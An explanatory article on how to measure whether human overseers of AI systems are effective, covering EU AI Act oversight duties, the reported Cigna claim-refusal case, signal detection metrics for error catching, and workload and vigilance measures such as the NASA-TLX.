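# Measuring whether human overseers can actually oversee AI systems

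## What does the law require of a human overseer, and when is oversight only nominal?

Human oversight of an AI system means monitoring the system and intervening when its operation or output creates a risk. The person who does this, the overseer, may also be the system's everyday user, such as a radiologist who reads scans after software has marked them or a recruiter working down a ranked list of candidates. Legislators favour human oversight because it seems to combine the speed and consistency of automation with a person who can catch its mistakes, and the European Union requires it by law for the AI systems it classes as high-risk. But an organisation can appoint and train an overseer and install a stop button while wrong outputs go through as before. Oversight is nominal when these measures are in place but do not reduce the harm they are meant to prevent.

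Many US states require a company doctor to review a claim before a health insurer can refuse it on medical grounds. At Cigna, one of the largest American insurers, an algorithm proposed the refusals. It compared each test or procedure with a list of the diagnoses for which Cigna would pay, and sent the mismatches to the doctors. The algorithm was closer to a lookup table than to what most people now call AI, but the doctors had the same role as a human overseer of AI recommendations. ProPublica, a non-profit newsroom, examined internal records with The Capitol Forum and reported that Cigna's doctors refused over 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. One doctor refused about 60,000 in a month, or nearly 3,000 per working day. A former Cigna doctor described submitting fifty at a time, and former employees said that the doctors saw no patient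 records. Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and disputed that its doctors rejected claims without examining them.

One of those refusals concerned a $350 blood test for vitamin D deficiency. A second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal on appeal. An outside doctor who read the medical record then found the test justified, and Cigna paid. If the records are accurate, Cigna had a qualified person where the rules required one, with the power to block a refusal but no realistic way of noticing a mistake.

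### What the provider owes and what the deployer owes

The EU AI Act divides responsibility for oversight between the provider, which develops the system and puts it on the market, and the deployer, the organisation that uses it. *Article 14*, in the European Commission's edition, mainly covers the provider's responsibilities. Its opening paragraph requires high-risk systems to be designed so that they can be "effectively overseen by natural persons" while in use. The aim is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The provider can build oversight measures into the system, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both.

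The provider must supply the system so that overseers can understand what it can and cannot do, monitor it for anomalies, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output in any particular case, and stop the system safely. Overseers must also be able to "remain aware" of their own possible tendency to over-rely on it. For remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database, two competent people must also separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, although national or EU law can waive this requirement for police, migration, border and asylum work.

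The list requires only that the overseer be "enabled" to do these things. Every item can be met even if the overseer misses an anomaly they could have spotted, or over-relies on software while fully aware of the tendency to do so. The word "effectively" in the first paragraph is more demanding. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) read it as a threshold that measures meet only if they are capable of reducing risk. But the Act does not define the word, and they expect that courts will have to work out its meaning case by case.

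Article 26 turns to the deployer, who must give the task to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support", as the European Commission's edition of *Article 26* has it. The deployer must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, suspend its use on finding reason to think that it presents a risk, and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. Otherwise the deployer remains free to organise its own staff and resources. Neither article contains a maximum caseload, a minimum time per decision or a limit on the length of a shift. A deployer that gave one well-trained employee 3,000 decisions a day would probably be failing to provide "necessary support", but a regulator would have to build that case from the word "necessary". (Standards bodies are working on something more concrete.)

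The Act also specifies little about who the overseer should be. *Challenges of Human Oversight*, Langer, Dachselt and colleagues' report of a 2025 seminar at the German computer science centre Schloss Dagstuhl, summarises a talk by the legal scholar Anne Lauber-Rönsberg. She noted that overseers can be employees who use the system in their own work or outsiders whom the deployer brings in. Private end users have no duty of oversight.

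None of this is binding yet. The rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the AI Omnibus, came into force on 27 July 2026, according to *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, by the law firm White & Case. Under the official text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, the sections containing both articles will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems under Annex III, which covers uses such as hiring and credit scoring. They will apply from 2 August 2028 to systems under Annex I, which covers AI in products already subject to EU safety law, such as toys. Systems already in use by the relevant date are covered only if their design changes significantly afterwards, except that providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such changes.

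The EU's General Data Protection Regulation restricts significant decisions based solely on automated processing. *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, from the Spanish data protection authority (AEPD), cites guidelines under which a reviewer who offers only a "token gesture" does not count as human involvement. UK law now uses the phrase "meaningful human involvement". *Meaningful human involvement*, from the British regulator (ICO), gives the example of a hiring manager who glances at low-scoring candidates before rejecting them, and classes those rejections as solely automated.

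### Workload, vigilance, fatigue and automation bias

People explain failures like the one at Cigna with several terms that are easy to confuse. One is workload, the demand a task places on a person relative to their capacity and time. In an extreme case given by the AEPD, a reviewer who receives 100 reports of 100 pages each every day would have to read and analyse 21 pages a minute, which neither competence nor authority would make possible.

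Vigilance is the ability to keep detecting rare, unpredictable events over a long period. It can fail when there is almost nothing to do, such as when someone watches a screen for hours and nothing goes wrong. The vigilance decrement is the decline in detection, or the slowing of responses, as such a watch goes on. Fatigue is a reduced capacity or willingness to continue a task. Its causes include time on task, lack of sleep, overload and monotony, so an overseer can tire from having either too much or too little to do.

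Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated output without checking it enough. Even a rested person with an easy caseload can show it. Sterz and colleagues point out that it is most likely when a system performs well, because it is then rational for a person with other things to do to pay less attention to the system. If nothing bad happens for a while, this becomes a habit. Improving a system may therefore make the person overseeing it check less carefully, though how far this happens with AI systems has to be tested by experiment.

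These conditions can also mask one another. On paper, a Cigna doctor with thousands of claims a day had an impossible workload. But one former doctor told ProPublica that it took "all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time". A doctor working that way might truthfully describe the job as light, because giving up on checking the claims reduces the workload.

### Four conditions, and a definition by results

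Sterz and colleagues propose that an overseer is effective if and only if four conditions hold together.

The first, causal power, means that the overseer can actually change the system or its effects. How much power is enough depends on the setting. A factory robot working beside a person may need a stop button, while for a tool that assesses university applications, it may be enough that the overseer can disregard a recommendation and report the problem. An overseer has no causal power if the stop button does not work or if nobody acts on their objections.

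An overseer has epistemic access when they know what the system is doing, what could go wrong, which interventions are available and what each would do. Their knowledge can have gaps as long as they know enough to deal with the risk.

Self-control means that the overseer can choose any of the available courses of action and carry it through. Severe lack of sleep can take this ability away, and so can the job itself. If watching a fleet of autonomous vehicles is so dull that a normal person's mind wanders, then on this account the oversight is ineffective because of the job rather than the person doing it.

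The last of the four conditions is fitting intentions, which means the overseer has to want to reduce the risks while giving due weight to other interests. Sterz and colleagues imagine a racist who has ample power, knowledge and self-control, but who overrides an admissions system whenever it ranks people of colour highly. A more ordinary case is an HR manager who must both pick the best candidates and check that the shortlist is fair. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), which draws on the same four conditions, acknowledges that interface designers may not be able to stop ill-intentioned people from overseeing badly, but suggests that a motivating job could make good intentions more likely.

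The Act covers the conditions unevenly. Sterz and colleagues find causal power and self-control in the provisions on overriding and stopping the system, and epistemic access in those on understanding and interpreting it. Fitting intentions have almost no counterpart in the Act, since the law regulates what people do. Sterz and colleagues also find it odd that Article 14 singles out automation bias when exhaustion, motivation and other biases matter too. Workload, vigilance and fatigue mostly affect self-control and epistemic access, which limits what scores for them could establish; an excellent vigilance score, for example, is no evidence that the stop button works.

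The conditions are weak as a test because they leave "sufficient" undefined. If an overseer's knowledge is sufficient only when it lets them recognise the wrong output in front of them, nobody can certify epistemic access without checking whether they recognise wrong outputs. If a training certificate is enough, the condition is easy to certify but guarantees little. Sterz and colleagues leave the threshold open on purpose, because settings differ and effectiveness comes in degrees. That seems right for a definition, but it doesn't give an auditor anything specific to measure.

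Two of the same researchers, Kevin Baum and Markus Langer, have since joined a larger group that emphasises results. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, which came out of the Dagstuhl seminar, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) define human oversight as deliberately monitoring and intervening with the goal of sufficiently mitigating risk, and judge its effectiveness by the "reduced likelihood of occurrence and severity of harms". They distinguish three levels of ambition. At the lowest, a person takes over when the system fails or reaches its limits. At the second, error detection, the person has to identify inadequate behaviour and decide whether to override it. At the highest, synergy, the person corrects wrong outputs and leaves sound ones alone, up to the point where person and system together do better than either would separately.

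An overseer who catches errors can still make the results worse by overturning correct decisions. Suppose a system gets 20 of 1,000 decisions wrong, and an overseer corrects 10 of them but also overturns 30 correct decisions. The overseer has caught half the errors, but the number of wrong decisions has risen from 20 to 40. If all the mistakes are equally serious, the organisation would have done better without the overseer.

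A definition based on harm is right in principle, because the law's purpose is to prevent harm, but it is hard to apply. Serious harms may be rare, so a year without one could mean that the overseer is good, or that the system is good and nobody is watching it. The overseer at the screen is also only one layer of the arrangement that Gaube and colleagues describe. In a hospital, a radiologist corrects the report on a single patient, a developer watches for a slow decline in the system's accuracy across many patients, and a compliance officer can order retraining. A fall in harm may be due to any of them.

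### Who carries the blame

Gaube and colleagues warn that badly designed oversight can create an illusion of human control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to do so. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Ben Green had already used this concern to argue against rules that require human oversight. Green surveyed 41 laws, proposals and policy documents and concluded that most research contradicts their shared assumption that people can reliably oversee algorithms. Green also argues that the rules cause harm because officials and the public worry less about a faulty algorithm when a person checks it, so agencies adopt tools that they would otherwise have had to fix or abandon. If a tool needs frequent overriding, Green recommends improving it, or no longer using it if that fails.

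The requirement also shifts blame onto the overseer. After a facial recognition system returned a false match and Detroit police wrongfully arrested a Black man, the three companies behind the system blamed the human operators, and the police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work. The chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. In Green's view, the people who chose to use such a system bear greater responsibility, and the overseer's presence lets them avoid it.

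The claim that people cannot oversee algorithms is empirical, and Sterz and colleagues, reviewing some of the same literature, call the results mixed and cite studies in which operators did catch errors. Green also leaves open how much oversight could improve with better design, such as having people make a preliminary decision before they see the algorithm's. The point about blame applies even if oversight improves, since Green holds that a reliable overseer would still draw attention away from the leaders who chose the system.

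The four conditions lend Green some support. Sterz and colleagues argue that causal power, epistemic access and self-control together make a person morally responsible. An overseer without them is therefore a poor target for blame, whatever their job description. Overseers seem to feel something similar. In *Don't blame me* (2026), participants who had no meaningful choice in their role in a drone crash felt less knowledgeable, and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash, than participants who had a choice.

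Green would still allow agencies to rely on human oversight, but before using an algorithm, an agency would have to justify it in writing, with evidence that the proposed form of oversight works, and win public approval. The proposal therefore depends heavily on what counts as evidence.

### Four kinds of measure

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) contrasts two ways to test compliance. An auditor can work through a checklist of requirements, such as adequate training for the overseer and a stop button. Or researchers can have overseers monitor a system for a set time and record whether they detect its errors and override them correctly. Checklists cost much less than experiments but may certify oversight that does not work, and an experiment's result may not carry over to another workplace. Measures of workload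 and vigilance fit neither approach, and avoided harm is also measured separately, so it helps to distinguish four kinds of measure. The table gives examples for a reviewer of insurance claims.

| Kind of measure | What it covers | Example | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditions | Time, training, authority, access to information | Minutes available per claim | Whether the reviewer uses them |
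| Overseer's state | Workload, vigilance, fatigue | Lapses of attention late in a shift | Whether an alert reviewer can recognise a wrongful refusal |
| Performance | Errors caught, and sound outputs wrongly rejected | Share of wrongful refusals that the reviewer stops | How much harm the missed ones do |
| Outcome | Harm avoided | Patients wrongly left with a bill, with and without the review | Which part of the arrangement made the difference |

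Evidence of the first two kinds is better at showing that oversight is inadequate than at showing that it works. A doctor who spends 1.2 seconds on each claim without opening the file can't review it properly, however alert they are, and no experiment is needed to establish that. With ten minutes, the full record and a good night's sleep, the same doctor could catch the error. Finding out whether they do requires measuring their performance. A score for the doctor's state, such as alertness, can substitute for that measurement only if someone has shown that it predicts which errors people catch.

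## How would one measure directly whether an overseer catches errors?

A direct test gives the overseer a set of AI outputs, some wrong and some correct, and records which ones the overseer objects to. A written test of knowledge cannot replace it. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (Peh, Dodgson and colleagues, 2026) points out that knowing that AI models make things up is different from catching a fabrication in one's own work under time pressure. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) proposes analysing such tests with signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study decisions based on uncertain evidence, such as whether a witness has seen a face before.

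### Hits and false alarms

Suppose an AI system recommends whether to pay 1,000 insurance claims, and 20 of its recommendations are wrong. A reviewer checks them all and objects to 61. Comparing the objections with the right answers gives this table:

| | Reviewer objects | Reviewer accepts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output wrong | 12 (hits) | 8 (misses) | 20 |
| Output correct | 49 (false alarms) | 931 (correct acceptances) | 980 |

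The hit rate, H, is the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer catches, here 12 of 20, or 0.60. The false alarm rate, F, is the share of correct outputs that the reviewer rejects, here 49 of 980, or 0.05. The prevalence of errors, e, is 0.02.

Neither the hit rate (H) nor the false-alarm rate (F) means much alone. A reviewer who rejected every recommendation unread would have a perfect hit rate. Wixted (2026), in the encyclopedia entry *Signal Detection Theory*, calls testing people on only one kind of item a surprisingly common mistake.

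Even a test with both kinds can mislead if it lumps different errors together. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) showed 1,339 Greek teachers a piece of student work marked 5 out of 10 that deserved either 8 or 2. Some teachers believed that a colleague had given the mark, others that an AI had. When the mark was too harsh, teachers' own marks were 22% further from the deserved one if they believed the 5 came from an AI rather than a colleague. When it was too generous, the supposed source made no significant difference. The experiment can't provide a false alarm rate because it included no correct marks. But it suggests that a tester should report H separately for wrongful refusals and wrongful payments.

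Overall accuracy is a poor guide to skill. The claims reviewer made the right call on 943 of the 1,000 recommendations, or 94.3%, but someone who accepted them all without reading them would have scored 98%. The override rate, here 6.1%, is also misleading because it combines the 12 justified objections with the 49 unjustified ones.

### Skill and readiness to object

Signal detection theory assumes that each output gives the overseer an impression of how likely it is to be wrong. Wrong outputs look more suspicious on average, but some look fine, and some correct outputs look odd. On a graph of how suspicious outputs look, the correct outputs form one bell curve and the wrong outputs form a partly overlapping one further to the right. The overseer objects whenever the impression is stronger than a threshold. The hit rate H and the false-alarm rate F then depend on how far apart the curves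 are and where the overseer sets the threshold.

The distance between the curves is the overseer's sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d prime":

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

The function z turns a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. Half the curve lies below the middle, so z(0.5) is 0. About 84% lies below the point one standard deviation above the middle, so z(0.84) is about 1. A spreadsheet can calculate z for other proportions. For the claims reviewer, z(0.60) is 0.25 and z(0.05) is −1.64, so the difference between them, d′, is about 1.9. Someone who objects equally often to wrong and correct outputs has a d′ of 0.

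The threshold is the response criterion, c:

c = −[z(H) + z(F)]/2

The criterion c is 0 when the threshold lies midway between the two curves, positive when the overseer needs more evidence than that before objecting, and negative when the overseer needs less. The reviewer's c is about 0.7, which indicates a bias towards accepting.

Suppose a colleague catches 92% of wrong outputs but also rejects 30% of correct ones. The colleague's d′ is also 1.9, so they are no better at recognising errors, but they are more willing to reject outputs. They would catch about six more errors and raise 245 more false alarms. Wixted notes that instructions and incentives can shift the criterion. A manager could therefore quickly raise the hit rate by telling staff to be stricter, without anyone getting better at recognising errors.

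In practice, too, people can have a high hit rate but be poor at telling wrong advice from right. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) pooled ten datasets in which people received AI advice on tasks such as diagnosing skin lesions and spotting deepfakes. When the advice contradicted a person's first answer, people rejected it 80% of the time if it was wrong and 66% of the time if it was right. Taking these figures as H and F gives a d′ of only about 0.4. They cover only the third or so of cases in which the person and the AI initially disagreed, so they leave out any error that both made.

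Interface design can shift the criterion while sensitivity stays the same. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, had 290 people judge whether a set of 16 words contained a particular theme. Some worked unaided, and others had various kinds of help from an AI that was right 70% of the time. Those who saw a recommendation needed less evidence to declare the theme present than those who worked unaided. Neither d′ nor overall accuracy differed significantly between the groups. People who knew more about the task had higher sensitivity, but their knowledge made no difference to the criterion. A hit here meant finding a theme that was present, whether or not the AI was wrong, so these scores are not comparable with scores for catching an AI's errors. Anyone who reports a d′ for oversight has to specify what counts as a hit.

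d′ also can't be calculated for an overseer who catches every error, because z(1) is infinite. A standard fix is to subtract half an item, so that 20 out of 20 becomes 19.5 out of 20. With so few errors, H is a rough estimate anyway. The formula also assumes that the two bell curves are equally wide, which Wixted says is often untrue of real data. To avoid that assumption, a tester can ask overseers to rate how sure they are that each output is wrong, on a six-point scale for example, and calculate H and F for each possible threshold. Plotting H against F gives a curve, and the area under it measures discrimination whatever the shape of the underlying distributions.

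Some hits are luck, so *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), which tested language models as overseers, also counted "right-reason hits", in which the overseer named the criterion that the output had violated. The same check would work for people. For example, a reviewer who objects to a wrongful refusal because of a misspelt name on the form has caught the error by accident and would probably miss the next one.

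### Does the review leave fewer errors behind?

The number of errors left after a review depends on H, F and e, and also on what happens to a correct output once the overseer has rejected it. If N is the number of outputs and w is the chance that a wrong override creates a new error, then

errors remaining = N[e(1 − H) + (1 − e)Fw]

The first term counts the wrong outputs that the overseer missed, and the second counts the correct outputs that ended up wrong because the overseer objected. In the claims example, the total is 8 + 49w. Without oversight, 20 errors would remain.

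If the reviewer has the last word on a yes-or-no decision, overturning a correct recommendation always produces a wrong decision, so w is 1 and 57 errors remain, almost three times as many as with no review. If each objection instead goes to a colleague who upholds all the justified ones and rejects nine out of ten of the others, w is 0.1 and about 13 errors remain. Review reduces errors only when w is below 12/49, or about 0.24. The same reviewer, with the same skill and criterion, can therefore reduce or increase errors depending on what happens after an objection.

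*Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026) found doctors in the harmful situation. Its 48 participants, including 18 final-year medical students, classified heart recordings as normal or abnormal with advice from an AI that was right on nine of the first ten. On those ten, the AI alone would have scored 90%, but the participants scored 81%. The choice was binary, so w was 1, and we can use the formula to work out how many correct outputs the participants rejected. They must have rejected between roughly 10% and 21% of them, depending on how often they caught the one wrong output.

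In later rounds, the AI's accuracy dropped to 60%, then 50%, then zero. The participants did better than the AI, but worse than participants who judged the same recordings before seeing its advice. Schlicker and colleagues suggest two standards for successful oversight: people and AI together should do better than the AI alone, or at least no worse than people alone. The errors-remaining formula uses the first standard, but when the AI is always wrong, people can meet it by getting a single answer right. A hospital that would otherwise leave diagnosis to unaided doctors needs the second standard as well.

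The formula also assumes that every error the overseer catches gets corrected, but a second reviewer may overrule a correct objection. Berger and colleagues examined a procedure in which a person and an AI decide independently and a second person settles any disagreement. When the AI was right, the second person sided with it 71% of the time, which corresponds to a w of 0.29. When the AI was wrong, the second person rejected its answer only 47% of the time, and so overruled more than half of the first person's correct objections. At those rates, the claims example would end with about 29 errors, which is worse than no review. Applying the rates to that example is a stretch, because the AI in their datasets was right only 77% of the time and its mistakes may have been harder to spot. Still, testers have reason to track what happens to justified objections as well as unjustified ones.

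Prevalence matters too. The formula implies that oversight reduces the number of errors only if

H/F > w(1 − e)/e

The claims reviewer's H/F is 12. When w is 1 and 2% of outputs are wrong, the right-hand side is 49, so the review does harm. If 20% were wrong, the right-hand side would be 4, and the same reviewer would cut the errors from 200 to 120. A more accurate system is therefore harder to improve by review, even if the rarity of errors doesn't affect the reviewer's attention.

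### When some errors cost more than others

Wrongly refusing a cancer treatment is usually far worse than wrongly paying for a blood test. Suppose the reviewer makes the final decision, and each error that slips through does k times as much harm as each one the reviewer creates. The harm is then 20k without review and 8k + 49 with it, so review is worthwhile once k exceeds 49/12, or about 4. Review that almost triples the number of errors can thus be justified if the new ones do little harm, such as paying some claims that the policy does not cover.

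The best criterion also depends on how much harm each kind of error does. If all errors are equally harmful and w is 1, the best criterion for a reviewer with a d′ of 1.9 is very high. The reviewer would then catch about 14% of wrong outputs and reject about 0.1% of correct ones, and errors would fall from 20 to between 18 and 19. No instruction about when to object could reduce errors further without higher sensitivity or a lower w. The reviewer's actual criterion would be best only if a missed error did about 13 times as much harm as a wrong override.

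To judge whether an overseer objects too often or too rarely, one must first decide how bad a needless objection is compared with a missed error. An insurer and its patients may well disagree about that, so a compliance test would need someone other than the insurer to set, or at least approve, the weight given to each kind of mistake.

### When nobody knows the right answer

All these calculations require someone to know which outputs were wrong. According to *Using Machine Bias to Measure Human Bias* (2024), organisations that want to find mistaken decisions typically lack a "gold standard", a record of the correct decisions. A biopsy can show whether a skin lesion was cancerous, but an employer never learns how the rejected candidates would have performed. In the vitamin D case at Cigna, the company's doctors and the outside doctor disagreed, so whether the first doctor missed an error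 depends on whose judgement the tester accepts.

A panel of experts can supply the reference answers, but even a very good panel's mistakes distort the scores when real errors are rare. Suppose the panel misjudges a random 2% of the 1,000 claims. It will label about 20 correct recommendations as wrong, roughly as many as there are real errors. The reviewer has no reason to object to these recommendations, so they would appear to catch about 33% of errors instead of 60%, and the measured d′ would fall from 1.9 to about 1.2. A tester can avoid this by planting errors whose right answers are known in advance.

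Unfairness is harder because experts may disagree about what it is. In their signal detection paper, Langer and colleagues accept that a tester must first choose a standard of fairness. The paper on compliance testing by Langer and colleagues adds that definitions of fairness cannot all be satisfied at once. One standard might require that equally qualified men and women have the same chance of being shortlisted, and another that the shortlist match the mix of applicants. Objecting to a shortlist could be a hit under one standard and a false alarm under the other. The test is fair to overseers only if they know beforehand which standard applies, and its results hold only for that standard.

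### Hidden patterns, late catches and ignored objections

Some unfairness is invisible in any single output. If a hiring tool shortlists 30% of male applicants and 20% of equally qualified women, each rejection may look defensible. A reviewer who sees applicants one at a time has almost no evidence of the bias, and a more skilled reviewer would not solve the problem. Gaube and colleagues suggest monitoring for such bias with data aggregated over days or weeks. Signal detection can still be used to test overseers on aggregated data if each test item is a month of decisions, with a bias present in some months and absent in others, but the test then needs many months' worth of real or simulated decisions.

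The table also doesn't show when the overseer objects. Someone who notices an hour later that an automated pump has delivered too much insulin has detected the error, but possibly too late to prevent the harm. A test of oversight should therefore count a hit only if the objection comes while the overseer can still do something. F is also harder to calculate for continuous monitoring, because a live feed has no natural number of correct outputs. The tester has to divide the watch into intervals, and d′ then depends partly on their length.

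Detecting errors also achieves nothing unless the overseer has what Sterz and colleagues call causal power. Suppose the insurer acts on only half of the reviewer's objections, chosen at random. With w at 0.1, about 16 errors remain instead of 13. If it acts on none, all 20 remain, however high the reviewer's d′. A tester should therefore record two hit rates, one for the errors the overseer flags and one for the errors the organisation stops.

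An overseer may also notice an error but not report it, perhaps because managers punish delays. In the table, this appears as a miss, just as an unnoticed error does. Confidential ratings of how suspicious each output seemed could help to distinguish the two. The difference matters because training overseers to spot errors would do little to make them report the ones they already notice.

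## How are workload and vigilance measured?

A low hit rate shows that an overseer misses errors, but not why. The overseer might have too little time for each case, lose concentration after the first hour, or never have learned what a wrong output looks like. Hiring more reviewers would solve only the first problem. Measures of workload and vigilance can help tell these causes apart, although researchers developed many of them for pilots and other machine operators, whose work differs from reviewing AI recommendations.

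### Time required and time available

The simplest measure of workload needs no equipment. It is the time that a task requires divided by the time available, a definition that Babaei, Dingler and colleagues (2025), in *Should we use the NASA-TLX in HCI?*, a review of workload measurement in human–computer interaction, credit to the psychologist Christopher Wickens. For an overseer who reviews separate cases,

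time-budget ratio = (number of reviews × minutes per review) / minutes available

Suppose an overseer has to review 200 AI recommendations in a 420-minute shift, and a proper review takes 4 minutes. The work requires 800 minutes, so the ratio of time required to time available is 800/420, or about 1.9. The overseer could review 105 recommendations properly and leave 95 untouched, or review all 200 in an average of 2.1 minutes each. The employer would need almost two full-time reviewers to bring the ratio down to 1.

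The result depends heavily on how the 4-minute figure is obtained. If the employer uses its reviewers' current average time, the ratio will rarely exceed 1, because reviewers with too many cases speed up until they can finish them in the time available. At the 1.2 seconds per claim reported at Cigna, 3,000 claims would take one hour, and the ratio for a 420-minute shift would be only 0.14. A tester should instead time people who are known to check carefully, ideally people who have caught most of the errors in a test.

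The ratio is too low if the time available includes time spent on other work. If the 420 minutes in the first example include an hour of meetings, the correct ratio is 2.2. An average over the whole shift can also hide a rush. With 100 reviews instead of 200, the ratio is 0.95, which looks manageable. But if 60 of them arrive at the start of the shift and need a decision within two hours, the ratio for those two hours is 2.

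If the ratio is well above 1, overseers can't carefully review every case, but they may not be reviewing any of them carefully even when it is below 1. The ratio also doesn't reflect what kind of attention the work needs. Under Wickens's multiple resource theory, two tasks interfere more when they draw on the same mental resource. As Babaei and colleagues explain, a driver can listen to directions more easily than read them because driving already occupies the eyes. An overseer who has to read an AI's explanation while watching a video feed may therefore struggle more than one who can listen to it, even if both have the same amount of time.

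### The NASA Task Load Index

Questionnaires ask people how demanding they found the work. The best known is the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), which has six scales. *Development of NASA-TLX (Task Load Index)* (Hart and Staveland, 1988) drew on ratings of ten possible factors from 16 experiments, ranging from simple laboratory tasks to aircraft simulations.

The respondent marks each scale on a line divided into 20 equal intervals, which gives a rating from 0 to 100. The respondent also compares the six scales in all 15 possible pairs, choosing the one in each pair that contributed more to the workload. A scale's weight is the number of times it is chosen, from 0 to 5. The table shows how an overseer's answers might look, with scale descriptions summarised from NASA's manual.

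| Scale | What the person rates | Rating | Weight | Rating × weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | Thinking, deciding, remembering, searching | 80 | 5 | 400 |
| Physical demand | Pushing, pulling, turning, controlling | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Temporal demand | Time pressure from the pace of the task | 70 | 4 | 280 |
| Performance | Success in reaching the task's goals, from good (0) to poor (100) | 40 | 2 | 80 |
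| Effort | How hard they worked to perform at that level | 60 | 3 | 180 |
| Frustration | Feeling insecure, discouraged, irritated or stressed | 50 | 1 | 50 |
| Total | | 310 | 15 | 990 |

The overall score is 990 divided by 15, or 66. Many researchers skip the comparisons and use the raw TLX, which is the plain average of the six ratings. Here that average is 310 divided by 6, or about 52, which is about 14 points lower for the same ratings.

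The weights were meant to allow for people meaning different things by "workload". But *Weight watchers* (Virtanen, Mansikka and colleagues, 2021) describes in detail some odd effects of the method. A respondent can't say that two scales are equally important. Anyone who answers consistently ends up with the weights 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0, however large or small the differences in importance seem to them. The top scale can never count for more than a third of the score, and the bottom one counts for nothing. In the example, if the overseer had rated physical demand at 100 instead of 10, the weighted score would still be 66, but the raw score would rise from 52 to 67.

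It is also unclear how much the weights improve the score. Hart (2006), in *NASA-Task Load Index (NASA-TLX); 20 Years Later*, found 29 studies that compared the two versions. The raw score was more sensitive to differences between tasks in some, less sensitive in others and equally sensitive in the rest. Babaei and colleagues say that researchers now recommend the raw version, but NASA still describes the index as a weighted average. Virtanen and colleagues think the plain average is justified only if all six scales matter about equally, which seems unlikely for physical demand in a desk job. As one alternative, they suggest giving the most important scale 100 points and each of the others 0 to 100, with ties allowed. When comparing two oversight designs, using the same version for both matters more than which version is used.

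No score on the index marks the point where workload becomes too high. Hart, who helped create the index, wrote that a useful "redline" was still a long way off. Babaei and colleagues cite a review of 556 papers in which scores averaged 42 and differed between fields and technologies. They also cite two samples of people who only had to wait, yet scored 12 and 15. Other evidence they cite suggests that equal steps on the scale do not represent equal steps in workload, so a drop from 80 to 60 with a new interface doesn't show that workload fell by a quarter.

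Ratings also depend on what people have just been doing. An overseer who tries a tolerable interface just after a terrible one may rate it as easier than it is, so a tester should vary the order. The performance scale can also cause errors because it runs from good to poor while the others run from low to high, an order that "has been confusing for some people", according to NASA's manual. With the weights in the table, an overseer who means to report excellent performance but marks 90 instead of 10 adds almost 11 points to their workload score.

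The index does not measure fatigue. An earlier version had a fatigue scale, but its developers dropped it because they found fatigue irrelevant to workload. A tired overseer with a light caseload could therefore score low.

Filling in the questionnaire during a shift interrupts the work, but a single rating at the end may reflect the worst half hour, the average or the total. Babaei and colleagues consider it unclear how much each contributes. Overseers could instead work undisturbed and rate each part of the session afterwards from a screen recording. According to NASA's manual, people in two simulations rated their workload while watching a reconstruction of what they had done, and these ratings correlated highly with the ones they had given at the time.

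### Secondary tasks

A tester can measure workload by giving the overseer a small extra task during the review, such as pressing a key whenever a tone sounds. An overseer with mental capacity to spare should be able to do both. Suppose the overseer responds to the tone in 400 milliseconds when doing nothing else and in 650 milliseconds while reviewing AI outputs. The score is the difference, 250 milliseconds. A larger slowdown suggests that the review leaves less capacity free.

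If multiple resource theory is right, the score also depends on the choice of secondary task. Reading a medical file occupies the eyes but not the ears, so a person might still respond quickly to tones when the reading is very demanding. A visual secondary task would probably be more sensitive, but it would also interfere more with the reading.

Adding tasks can seriously worsen performance on the main one. In an experiment described in *Mental Workload in Neuropsychology*, adults with HIV used a joystick to keep a moving symbol inside a target area. Their average tracking error was 21.6 with this task alone, 31.8 with a second task and 49.5 with a third. The exact figures may not carry over to other people, and these tasks were probably more demanding than listening for a tone. But a secondary task could easily make an overseer miss errors they would otherwise have caught. Testers who want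 both the hit rate and the spare capacity should measure them in separate sessions.

People also choose which task to neglect. One overseer may respond to every tone immediately and skim the files, while another reads carefully and lets the tones wait. The first appears to have the lighter workload if the tester looks only at responses to the tones. The tester can ask everyone to put the review first, but has to record performance on both tasks to see whether they did. Using a duty that is already part of the job, such as answering messages, avoids adding an artificial task, but a slow reply might only mean that the message looked unimportant.

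### Eyes, brain and heart

Researchers can record physiological measures throughout a shift without asking the overseer any questions. They have tried heart rate and its variability, pupil size, blinks, eye movements, skin conductance and electroencephalography (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. *Combining and comparing EEG, peripheral physiology and eye-related measures* found that none was clearly best. One earlier review had rated heart rate variability the most reliable, another had favoured heart rate itself, and several studies had favoured EEG.

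All these signals also respond to things other than mental work. Pupils widen with effort but shrink in bright light, so a brighter screen could look like a lower workload. Heart rate rises when someone climbs stairs. To reduce such problems, researchers usually compare each person's signals with that person's resting state. They also often train a statistical model to distinguish periods they have labelled, for example as high or low vigilance, but errors in those labels limit how accurate the model can be.

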